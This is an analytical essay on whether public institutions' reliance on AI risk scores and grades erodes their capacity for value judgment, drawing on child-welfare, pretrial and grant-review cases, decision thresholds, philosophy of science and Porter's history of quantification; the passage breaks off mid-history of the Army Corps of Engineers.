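# Does reliance on quantified AI outputs erode institutions' capacity for value judgment?

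## The question and the terms it needs

Government offices, hospitals and courts make a growing share of their decisions with the help of numbers that AI systems produce. These numbers are appealing because a good formula can be more accurate and more consistent than a tired official. But people in these institutions who work with such numbers every day may lose the ability to judge what matters and which trade-offs are acceptable, and they may need that ability to keep AI systems under control.

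An official in a county child-welfare office might open a file and find a teacher's report that a pupil often comes to school hungry and unwashed, with a risk score of 7 out of 10 beside it. She would then have to either send a caseworker to the family or close the file.

Douglas County, Colorado, has a tool much like this one. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in which teams of caseworkers there sorted 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams saw a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model computes from 460 predictors, mostly records of a family's past contact with child welfare and public benefits. The score ranks children by the predicted chance that the authorities will remove them from home within two years. At the time of the study, children with scores below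 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and children with the top score of 20 had a 35 percent chance, so about two-thirds of the highest-scoring children could be expected to stay at home. If the official's tool works the same way, her 7 out of 10 is a ranking, not a 70 percent probability. The Douglas County model also ignores the current report, so nothing the teacher wrote would have changed its score.

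Even with a flawless prediction, an official must still decide whether to visit a family. A visit may protect a child, but it may also frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, and it takes hours that a caseworker could have spent on someone else. Deciding how likely harm must be to justify a visit is a value judgment. A value judgment is a decision about what matters, how much, and which trade-off is acceptable, whereas a prediction is about what will happen. The official's discretion is her authority to decide the case on its merits where no rule dictates the result, and an office can keep its discretion but use it badly. The office's evaluative capacity is its ability to make, explain and revise value judgments, which lies in its people, procedures and training.

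Douglas County had a reason to want a score. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) reports that researchers ran a model on old cases and found that staff working without the model had closed the files of many children with the highest scores and had referred many with the lowest scores for investigation.

### The numbers institutions use

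"Quantified AI output" covers any score, probability, ranking, grade or threshold-based recommendation that an AI system gives to a decision-maker. Statistical risk scores are the older and more common type. To build one, a developer finds which facts in past records were associated with some later event and turns the pattern into a formula that returns a number for each new case.

Government offices often use such models to choose which files get attention. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing one that selects claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for review. The department says staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Hospitals use scores to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of readmission. ASTP (2025), the technology-policy office of the US health department, found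 that 71 percent of American hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024. In courts, the best-known example is the Public Safety Assessment, a simple formula by the standards of 2026. Its makers analyzed 750,000 past criminal cases and settled on nine factors that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial, Good Morning America reported. Defendants receive scores from 1 to 6, and each jurisdiction decides how to act on them.

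Language models have added grades to this stock of predictions, such as a mark for the quality of a grant application. A risk score can later be checked against whether the event occurred, but a mark for merit predicts no event, so it is usually compared with the judgments of human experts. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six openly available models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best model agreed with reviewers only slightly less than reviewers agreed with one another, with average rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.24 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). The gap was much wider for members of the final funding panels, at 0.14 against 0.38. These were small models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Yusuf thought the scores were too weak to replace the panel but possibly good enough to help identify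 the weakest proposals for early rejection.

CRANE, a research network supported by the public funder UK Research and Innovation, used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After academics protested, CRANE promised to redo the review, as Times Higher Education reported in *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, a 2025 conference paper, describes a more routine deployment, in which a system raised reviewers' productivity on citizens' reimbursement claims by 20.1 percent.

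### Deference, displacement, relocation and erosion

If the official sends a caseworker, the record will show a score of 7 and a visit, but she may have reached that decision in quite different ways.

She may have deferred. Deference means following an output without weighing it. In this case, she would have seen the 7, thought "high", and never read the teacher's account, even though she may be able to judge such cases alone.

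The county may instead have adopted a rule that every score of 7 or more gets a visit. The official then just passes on the result. This is displacement, which means that nobody exercises judgment at a point where somebody used to. CRANE's tool displaced the reviewers' judgment on half the applications. Displacement can also happen without a rule, if every official in the office defers to the score out of habit.

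However, somebody chose 7 as the threshold, and setting it there rather than at 8 means accepting more needless visits in order to reach more children at risk. Somebody also chose to predict removal from home rather than, for example, injury. This is relocation: people still exercise judgment, but they are the people who design the formula or write the rule. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes how AI systems turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability, and notes that each translation involves choices about values as well as technique. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) uses the term "value laundering" for officials presenting such choices as purely technical.

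Erosion is a decline in the ability itself, so that it is missing when the tool is taken away. Douglas County's model ran once a day at the close of business, so some reports that arrived after 5 pm had no score. Such reports could have helped test for erosion. If an office's judgment had eroded, its staff would handle unscored reports worse than their predecessors did before the tool arrived. The decline might not show when staff could see a score.

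From outside, these responses are hard to distinguish from one another, or from an official reading everything, thinking it over and agreeing with the score. A high rate of agreement between staff and tool is consistent with all of them. The record can also make a score look more influential than it was. Eiermann and colleagues list several other responses described in earlier research: officials may adjust a score for its known flaws, resist the tool outright, or open the score because the rules require it and then ignore it.

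A recent American lawsuit shows how hard it can be to learn even the basic facts about an institution's use of AI. *What the TRAX AI Procurement Case Could Mean for Grant Funding Decisions* (Howard, 2026) summarizes *TRAX International Corp. v. United States*, in which a company challenged the award of an Army contract. An Army analyst had used an AI platform to evaluate three competing proposals, and the government argued that the results were unreliable and had played no part in the decision. It later emerged that the AI evaluations had reached the contracting officer and members of the evaluation board. The court held that the evaluations had therefore been considered, whether or not anyone relied on them, and ordered the government to add them to the record. One AI evaluation then turned out to share nearly identical language with parts of the official one. This is strong evidence of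 influence, but it does not settle whether the evaluators deferred to the AI or read the proposal, agreed with the AI's assessment, and borrowed its wording.

Outsiders often do not know how widely institutions use AI. When asked what share of child maintenance cases staff handle with help from AI, the UK Department for Work and Pensions replied that it has no such data and that AI does not replace human decision-making (UK Parliament, *Children*, 2026). California officials reported six high-risk AI systems in 2026, a year after reporting none (Johnson, *California admits using high-risk AI*, 2026).

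### Anchoring and override

A score can shape a decision even when the official does weigh the file. Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. The official might put the risk at 4 if she read the teacher's account without a score, but at 6 if she saw the 7 first and read the account just as carefully. In the second case she has not deferred to the score, and she would sincerely report that she made up her own mind. A researcher can detect the effect by giving comparable officials the same file with different scores and comparing their estimates.

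Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe anchoring as a greater readiness to agree with an AI system's decision when people see it before forming their own. They distinguish it from automation bias, in which people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Douglas County told its teams to look at the score only after their first discussion and assessment. The team can then form a view without the score's influence, and an observer can compare the team's decision before and after it sees the score.

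An override is a human decision that departs from what the tool recommends. A score of 7 alone is not a recommendation. If county rules call for a visit whenever the score is 7, closing the file instead is an override. Without such a rule, it is not an override, even if it seems inconsistent with the score. American courts usually attach recommendations to pretrial scores, but mostly as advice, and RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that judges frequently ignore them.

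Overrides leave a record, so their rate can be used to measure whether people are still exercising judgment, but it needs careful interpretation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that agencies monitor override rates, and treats an official who never overrides, or who seems to do so at random, as evidence that no meaningful oversight is taking place. However, someone who works with a very accurate tool should rarely override it, and someone who overrides it often may be judging badly.

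### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the worry can take the form of an argument:

1. Institutions that adopt authoritative numbers stop exercising judgment on what the numbers cover.
2. Judgment that people do not exercise decays, or never forms in newcomers.
3. AI outputs act on institutions as earlier numbers did, or more strongly.
4. Oversight of AI depends on the same judgment.

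Therefore, AI deployment weakens the oversight of AI.

Earlier work already covers parts of this. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI degrades the capacities people need to oversee it. They build on an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge identified in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Šucha (2026), in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, applies the idea to ministries, courts and regulators, where he expects the loss to go unnoticed because output does not decline. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, extend the concern to the rule of law, universities and the free press.

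A number is authoritative, roughly, when an official needs a reason to depart from it but none to follow it. Not every score has that authority. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) observes that scores that misrepresent risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them. To show that an authoritative number has led an institution to stop judging, a study would have to compare the same kind of decision before and after the number was introduced, and find that people had stopped weighing something they used to weigh. It would also have to rule out that they still weigh it and agree with the number. One way judgment might stop is through value capture, in which a simplified, usually numerical, version of a value replaces the richer original. *Value Capture* describes people who internalize an institution's metrics and so narrow their own values.

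Good results do not answer this question. In the field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025), child-welfare workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 and kept full autonomy. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions, and children's later hospitalizations for conditions associated with maltreatment fell. The workers may have done better by combining the score with their own judgment or by relying on the score.

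The claim about decay needs a different test, in which people work without the tool. Šucha suggests that institutions periodically measure what their people can do without the system and track the gap between assisted and unassisted performance. The results would support the argument only if they showed a decline in value judgment, and not merely in speed or skill at prediction. Newcomers need separate study, since they may have no earlier ability to lose. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced staff at a child abuse hotline made decisions that tracked the risk score more closely than those of senior staff. This could be an early sign that they will never develop the skill, or it could be sensible caution that they will outgrow. Only a study that followed the same workers for years could distinguish the two. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning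 For?* (2026) proposes that when an institution changes a practice, it write down which capacity the old practice formed and who still needs it. Without a baseline of this kind, a later decline would be difficult to prove.

Comparing AI outputs with earlier numbers, such as exam marks, point tables and cost-benefit ratios, requires evidence that both change conduct in the same ways and under similar pressures. It is not enough that both are numbers. AI outputs may have a stronger effect. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that AI now produces competent-looking judgment, including selecting, ranking and certifying, at a cost approaching zero. If so, AI can also do the part of the decision that a risk score left to the official. But a grade that comes with written reasons also gives the official something to argue with, unlike a bare score.

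Finally, the report needs to ask whether such erosion would weaken oversight, which means monitoring an AI system, judging its conduct and aims, and correcting or stopping it. Showing this would require identifying which of these tasks call for value judgment and which call only for technical knowledge. It would also require a connection between the people who rely on AI outputs and the people who oversee AI. The child-welfare official oversees the tool she uses, but she does not inspect the most advanced AI models. If separate specialists do that work, they could keep their capacity for value judgment even as her office loses its own.

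The conclusion also depends on who now makes the judgment the official used to make. If the county's own staff set the threshold, explain it in public and revise it when it works badly, they have taken over that judgment and the county may have lost nothing. If a vendor set the threshold at 7 and nobody in the county could say why, the vendor may still be able to make the judgment, but no one in the county can tell when the threshold should change.

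## What a value judgment is, and what a score leaves undecided

A disagreement is about values if it would remain even after both sides agreed on all the facts. A county cannot determine from records of past cases whether to set its threshold for a visit at 7 or at 8. The records can show how often children with a score of 7 later entered care, but two officials could agree on every such figure and still disagree about whether to visit.

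### Prediction, preference, expertise and discretion

Later events show whether a prediction was right. Prediction is harder to distinguish from value judgment when the predicted event itself results from someone's value judgment. In Douglas County, that event is a child's removal from home, which happens when the authorities judge the home not good enough. Even if a model forecast these decisions perfectly, someone would still have to judge whether they were right. If officials had been too quick to remove children from poor families, the model would predict that they would keep doing so.

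A value judgment needs a justification because other people have to live with it, whereas a personal preference, such as an official's liking for morning visits, does not. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, retells a hard case from the philosopher Ward, in which a politician votes for more generous healthcare for the elderly because he will profit from the nursing-home company he owns. In public he argues that the present system is unequal. His wish for money is a preference, but his argument about inequality is a value judgment, and other people can test it on its merits even though it was not why he voted. An institution can therefore tolerate mixed motives among its staff, as long as somebody examines the reasons they give.

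Technical expertise is knowing how to reach a goal and what will follow from a choice. Some choices are only partly technical. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013) describes a tool that criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania built for Philadelphia's probation department. It sorts people starting probation into high, moderate and low risk, based on what they will probably do in the next two years. A statistician can explain that a five-year forecast would need older data. But whether a violent crime in the third year should affect how closely an officer supervises someone now is a value judgment, and a statistician working alone could make it without realizing it.

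An official can make a value judgment without discretion. Suppose a rule requires her to close every file with a score below 7, and she thinks this is wrong for a family with a score of 6. She closes the file and writes to her manager that the rule should allow exceptions for very young children. She has judged what matters and given a reason. An office that takes discretion away from its staff may keep their capacity for value judgment for some time if managers read such letters and act on them.

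### The threshold, worked through

Suppose that a court must detain a defendant before trial or release him, and that p is the probability that he will do serious harm if released. Let F measure how bad it is to detain someone who would have done no harm, and M how bad it is to release someone who then does harm. For simplicity, let correct decisions count as zero on the same scale.

Detaining him is a mistake only if he would have been harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Releasing him is a mistake only if he does harm, so its expected cost is p × M. Detention has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

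p > F/(F + M)

Two courts that accept the same prediction, p = 0.5, can then reach opposite decisions:

| | F | M | Threshold | Expected cost of detaining | Expected cost of releasing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Detain |
| Court B | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Release |

A better model might lead to fewer such disagreements. If its estimate of p were 0.02 or 0.98, both courts would act alike. The choice of F and M matters most when the estimate falls in between, as it often does in predictions of human behavior.

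The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so that ratio can be worked out from the threshold. An office that acts at a threshold t is behaving as if a missed case were (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless intervention, even if nobody there has ever thought about it. An office that considered the two errors equally bad would have a threshold of 0.5, and would never visit anyone based on Douglas County's top score alone, which meant a 35 percent chance of removal. An office that visited every child with at least a 5 percent chance of removal would be treating a missed case as 19 times as bad as a needless visit.

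Philadelphia's probation department chose its ratio openly. The researchers could not build the tool without one, and the department's leaders decided that wrongly placing a dangerous person in a lower category was 2.6 times as bad as wrongly treating someone as high risk. In the formula above, that ratio would give a threshold of about 0.28. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the researchers, insisted that statisticians should not make this choice, because the agency's leaders would live with the consequences of any error. That is a good reason not to leave the choice to statisticians, but probationers and victims also live with the consequences.

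The department also decided, after weeks of studying caseloads and staffing, that about 15 percent of probationers should fall into the high-risk group. This target can conflict with its stated cost ratio. If more than 15 percent of probationers score above the threshold the ratio implies, the department must either find more officers or accept more missed cases than the ratio justifies.

A high value for M can produce many false alarms. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance describes a model built for the same department to identify future killers. The department considered a death much worse than unnecessary supervision, and the final model correctly classified 43 percent of the people who went on to commit a homicide and 93 percent of those who did not. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 1,000 will kill someone. A model with these rates would correctly flag about 4 of them, along with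 about 69 people who will not kill anyone. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what happens to the 69, since extra meetings with a probation officer would harm them far less than prison.

### Can an expert report only the probability?

The people who built the official's score may have made value judgments of their own, even if she hopes they left those to her. Philosophers of science debated a similar question about scientists in the 1950s. Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient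 than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was enough.

Rudner's argument applies well to a tool that labels a family "high risk". Somebody chose the probability at which the label applies, and they could not have chosen it from the data alone.

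Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to this argument that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The evidence that it is safe might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a physician who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will fail one of them, and applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for those with less at stake. If the scientist states only the probability, the vet and the physician can each apply their own threshold.

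Child welfare offices also make many kinds of decisions about the same child. Suppose a child has a 20 percent chance of coming to serious harm. An unnecessary offer of free school meals does almost no damage, so F is tiny and 20 percent is more than enough to justify offering them. It may or may not justify a home visit. Most people would want to be far more certain before taking the child away from her parents. Staff can use the 20 percent figure in all three decisions, but a single "high risk" label cannot suit them all.

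Rudner had foreseen this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20 percent, and has therefore made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. But he considered Rudner's objection among the strongest against his view, and he admitted that the view bears little resemblance to how people practice science. Physics books, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them a probability.

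Rudner's objection matters in practice when an institution is about to adopt a tool. The county has to decide how sure it must be that the 20 percent is not really 10 percent. More testing takes time and money, so at some point somebody decides that the tool is good enough to use. A sensible person would demand more testing of a tool that guides removals than of one that guides school meals. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the form in which they must communicate their results. Risk scores raise the same issue, because whoever drew the line between a 3 and a 4 on the Public Safety Assessment decided which differences in risk a judge would see.

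Jeffrey's proposal also requires an actual probability. The official cannot compare a score of 7 out of 10 with F/(F + M) until she knows how often children with that score come to harm.

### Choices that come before the probability

Another problem with leaving values to the user is that someone must choose an outcome to predict, a set of past cases to learn from and a way of measuring error before anyone can calculate a probability.

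The choice of which outcome to predict determines which harms count. Philadelphia's department defined a serious crime as murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, rape or arson, which leaves out robbery. An officer who thinks robbery should be included cannot correct for this by lowering her threshold, because the model was not built to predict robbery.

The choice of data can matter just as much. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, used census data to train pairs of models to predict Americans' incomes in 2018, one on the previous year's data and the other on the previous four years'. With well-tuned models, about a tenth of the predictions differed by at least 10 percent within a pair, but the two models were about equally accurate overall, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either. They also cite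 research on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis, in which near-optimal models' predictions for the same person often differed by 20 to 40 percentage points. If one model put a defendant at 0.3 and another at 0.6, Court A would release him under the first and detain him under the second.

Höltgen and Williamson conclude that when a model makes predictions about people, there is no true probability for it to approximate. A woman's risk of lung cancer depends on whether one compares her with other people of her age, with smokers of her age, or with smokers of her age in her own country, and with enough details she is the only person in her group. They criticize Austria's public employment service for defending its model by claiming that the predictions followed job seekers' "real chances" as far as possible.

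Even if every child had a true probability of entering care, nobody could observe it. A county can check whether the share of top-scoring children who enter care matches the forecast, but several models could pass that check while giving top scores to different children.

Some choices about data are also choices about fairness. The third version of Philadelphia's tool used 12 predictors, including a person's ZIP code, so two people with otherwise identical histories could receive different forecasts because of where they lived. Barnes praised the tool for treating people with the same data in the same way, even if they came from different parts of the city, but people with different ZIP codes do not have the same data.

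The choice of how to measure error is even less visible. Philadelphia's cost ratio was built into the model, which outputs a category, so an official who thought that missing a violent offender was ten times as bad as a false alarm could not simply apply her own ratio to the result. She could do so more easily with a model that returns probabilities, but its developers may still have accepted a version that was right on average and wrong about a small group. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that developers make value-laden choices inside the algorithm as well as in selecting data and acting on results. Sterkenburg recounts one of her examples, in which women took doses of a sleeping drug that were too high because its trials had ignored differences between male and female metabolism, a simplification that might have looked harmless.

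Sterkenburg thinks some arguments of this kind are too hasty, since developers often have good reasons for preferring one algorithm to another that concern learning from data and have little to do with ethics. But he agrees that value judgments inevitably enter when people put those reasons into practice. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, adds that machine-learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions. An official without a score also has some idea of which harms count and which past cases are relevant, and she may never have written it down. So the values in a score are not a reason to prefer unaided officials. But a developer who wants to leave values to the user should provide, along with the probability, an account of the choices that produced it and some way to get them changed.

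### When the costs have no common scale

The threshold formula requires F and M to be on the same scale. In child welfare, F might be a family's fear and its lost trust in social services, while M is an injury to a child. To set M at twice F, someone has to judge that the injury is twice as bad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two things are incommensurable if no common scale can measure how much better one is than the other. They are incomparable if no positive comparison, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. An official can be sure that a child's broken arm is worse than an unpleasant half-hour with a caseworker without being able to say that it is 40 times worse. The official may therefore know what to do even though the formula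 lacks a number it needs.

Other cases are harder. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither career seems better than the other. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses what she calls the small-improvement argument to challenge the inference that the two careers are equally good. Suppose the lawyer's salary rises by $500 a year. If the careers had been exactly equal in value, law would now be better. But someone who could not choose between them before probably still could not. If that person is right that law is still not better, the careers were not equal, although neither was better.

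Chang proposes that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Other philosophers think that such options are incomparable, that the comparison is vague, or that one is better but people cannot tell which.

A public office can face the same difficulty. Suppose a county can afford either breakfast for 200 pupils or respite care for 12 parents of severely disabled children. Its staff have studied both plans and cannot say that either is better. Then someone finds the money for one more breakfast. If the staff still cannot say which plan is better, the two were probably not equal in value. The same may be true of F and M. If a family's distress and a child's injury are on a par over some range, there may be no single correct threshold, and a county could reasonably defend 0.3 or 0.4.

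### Could a formula settle such cases?

A utilitarian would answer that it could, at least in principle. On this view, how well people's lives go is what ultimately matters, so a family's fear and a child's injury can be compared on a common scale, even if they are hard to measure. The extra $500 might fail to settle the choice of career only because the person's estimates are too rough for so small a sum to make a difference, so that failure does not prove that the careers have no common scale.

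Decision theorists can defend formulas without saying what is valuable. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximizing the expected value of some numerical scale. People who violate the conditions may end up worse off. Suppose an office has plan A and considers it on a par with plan B. It swaps A for B, then swaps B for a slightly worse version of A, which it also considers on a par with B. Each swap seemed acceptable, but the office now has a worse plan than it started with.

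There is also a practical argument for putting a number on a trade-off, probably the strongest one for a government office. Staff make the trade-off whether or not they write it down. If one team visits families at a 5 percent risk and another only at 30 percent, the teams weigh missed cases against unnecessary visits very differently, and whether a family gets a visit can depend on which team opens its file. A written ratio would expose the difference and allow the county to correct it.

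These are good reasons for an institution to adopt a ratio, but they do not show that a correct ratio existed before the institution chose one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that a person faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who finds two careers on a par does neither. The office in the example could also avoid its bad second swap by remembering which plan it had given up. And the theorem derives numbers from a person's preferences, so it cannot establish which preferences anyone should have. Jeffrey used such calculations throughout his paper, but he set aside whether numerical utilities can be justified, which he considered even harder than justifying probabilities.

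Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) argue that algorithms can often compare very different things rationally, as long as they compare them with respect to a particular value and can return "on a par" instead of always naming a winner. Such a tool could pass the hardest cases to a person. Its designers would have to be careful with other rules, though, including the plausible rule that a plan is better overall if it is better for one person and not worse for anyone else. The philosopher Brian Hedden shows that once options can be on a par, this rule can rank plans in a circle, with each plan above the next and the last above the first.

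So a formula can settle a hard case in the sense that it produces a decision, and an office that must treat similar families alike may be right to use one. Its staff then make their value judgment when they choose the weights, and they need to reconsider them when the results look wrong.

A formula also covers only the features somebody thought to include. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe good judgment as the ability to see what matters in a particular situation. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy combatant as a lawful target but miss something that should make soldiers hesitate. Wood and Rebera believe that no set of rules can capture this ability, and they argue that if one could, engineers would probably have built it into the machines. This argument is weak against AI systems that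 learn from examples, so if those systems lack judgment, it must be for some other reason. Language models, for instance, can pick out a telling detail in a teacher's report, even though nobody gave them a list of everything that might matter in one.

### Three accounts of what calculation omits

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give the narrowest account. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), they separate prediction from judgment, which they define as working out the payoff of each action in each possible situation. A bank that notices a suspicious card payment, for example, has to weigh the losses from fraud against the harm of annoying an honest customer. In the threshold example, judgment would mean choosing F and M. The economists expect cheaper prediction to make this skill more valuable, but they also think machines can take on some of it. People can sometimes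 work out the payoffs in advance and program them into a machine, and a machine that observes enough human decisions may learn to predict them.

This definition is precise and makes clear what a risk score leaves out, but it suits a bank better than a public office. A bank can measure most payoffs by their effect on its own profits, whereas the burdens of a child-welfare decision fall on families who may dispute how the office weighs those burdens. The definition also takes the list of possible actions as given, but an official can think of a new one. The official who reads that a pupil comes to school hungry might phone the school, learn that the family's benefits have stopped, and realize that a call to the benefits office would do more good than a visit.

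In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes "reckoning" from "judgment". Reckoning is the kind of calculation that existing computers do well. He uses "judgment" for deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and on taking responsibility for what one does. Someone with judgment knows that a file is only a description of a child, and cares whether the description is true. Smith doubts that more powerful reckoning will be enough to give machines such judgment, though he does not claim that they could never have it. He also worries that people who are impressed by reckoning will come to expect nothing more from human thought. This is close to the worry that relying on AI outputs erodes institutions' capacity for value judgment.

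Commitment of this kind is hard to test for. An official at the end of a long shift may have little of it, and an AI agent can now look up further records and point out that two of them conflict. A family might reasonably ask whether a lack of commitment leads to worse decisions. Smith's account suggests looking for failures where the record is misleading in an unfamiliar way, since a person who cares about the child has a reason to keep checking after the file looks complete.

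Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, objected on moral grounds to letting computers replace human judgment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a program can do once someone has fixed the criteria, from choosing, which requires judgment. When some of his contemporaries asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer, Weizenbaum found the question offensive. He thought people should not give a computer the job even if it could match a judge's rulings, because its understanding would not come from living a human life, with a body, a childhood and a need for other people. Improvements in AI since 1976 do not answer this objection. But it will not persuade someone who cares more about whether a child is safe than about who made the decision, and Weizenbaum offers no way to work out how many worse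 decisions people should accept to keep a human judge.

The three accounts lead to different verdicts on a system that a county could build today. Suppose a language model reads the teacher's report, applies values of F and M that the county's elected leaders have approved, and gives clear reasons for recommending a visit. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would find nothing missing, provided the approved values were right for this family. Smith would ask who would notice if the report were about the wrong child. Weizenbaum would object if the recommendation took effect without anyone having to choose, even if every visit proved necessary.

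## Why institutions replace judgment with numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to strict rules of calculation when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to insist on their own judgment. It is hard to accuse a county official of favoring a friend if anyone who followed the rules would have reached the same number. Porter thinks institutions often adopt formulas for this protection rather than because the formulas give better answers than their staff.

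The ideal behind such rules is mechanical objectivity, which means that anyone who follows a procedure gets about the same result. That result can still be inaccurate, just as a bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many gives the same wrong weight to everyone who reads it.

Porter uses income tax as an example in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). Nobody has found a formula for what each person fairly owes. A government could appoint expert accountants to decide what every citizen should pay, and Porter grants that they might do better than detailed rules. But assessments would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect the accountants of abusing their power. So tax authorities write detailed rules instead, and add more as taxpayers' advisers search for loopholes.

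American accountants lost some of their discretion under similar pressure. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the profession argued that a company's figures are often misleading by themselves, and that the public should rely on an accountant's judgment of what they mean. But regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts that did not follow a standard. The profession created its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. In 1941 the accountant Walter Wilcox was still protesting that costs "give a false impression of accuracy", according to Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024).

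Porter's theory explains why institutions adopt numbers, but it leaves open whether the numbers are any good. The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), which criticizes the culture of performance metrics, concedes that standardized measurement often leads to better decisions than personal experience and expertise. An agency that adopts a formula to protect itself may therefore also make better decisions. It can also be hard to tell whether an institution wants better decisions or protection from blame. Douglas County had evidence that its staff were closing the files of children with very high scores, but child-welfare offices also face public anger when a child they knew about dies. Bail judges may welcome a score partly because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

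### How the Army engineers came to calculate

Porter's main American case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and shipping channels. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* recounts that early in the twentieth century, other officials usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. Congress did not press for them either, because the committees that oversaw the Corps consisted of members who wanted projects for their own districts.

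Spending on water projects then grew, and so did the pressure to justify it. According to the National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the Flood Control Act of 1936 supported federal flood-control projects if their benefits, "to whomsoever they accrue", exceeded their estimated costs. The quoted phrase contains a value judgment, because it counts benefits the same no matter who receives them. A levee that adds $1,000 to the value of a rich landowner's estate and costs poor tenants downstream $900 passes the test.

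The law did not immediately change the Corps' methods. Porter found that the Corps had to spell them out in detail mainly because powerful opponents attacked its results. Utility companies saw public dams that generated electricity as creeping socialism, and argued that the Corps had exaggerated the benefits by ignoring how demand for power varies over the day. Railroads made similar complaints about canals. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and interest rate assumptions. They won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

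Other government agencies caused the Corps even more trouble. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. The Corps was responsible for flood control and the Bureau for irrigation, so a presidential directive assigned the dam to the agency whose purpose would bring the larger benefits. This didn't settle the matter, because each agency measured benefits by its own method and the results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open political fight lasted for more than a decade.

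The agencies tried to negotiate a common method. When that failed, they looked to economics for principles that could justify one method over another and increasingly recruited academic economists to apply them. The Bureau of the Budget supervised the work. In the 1950s it issued a circular on evaluating water projects, and a committee of the agencies produced a guide known as the Green Book. According to Porter, the agencies sacrificed their autonomy and their traditional ways of planning.

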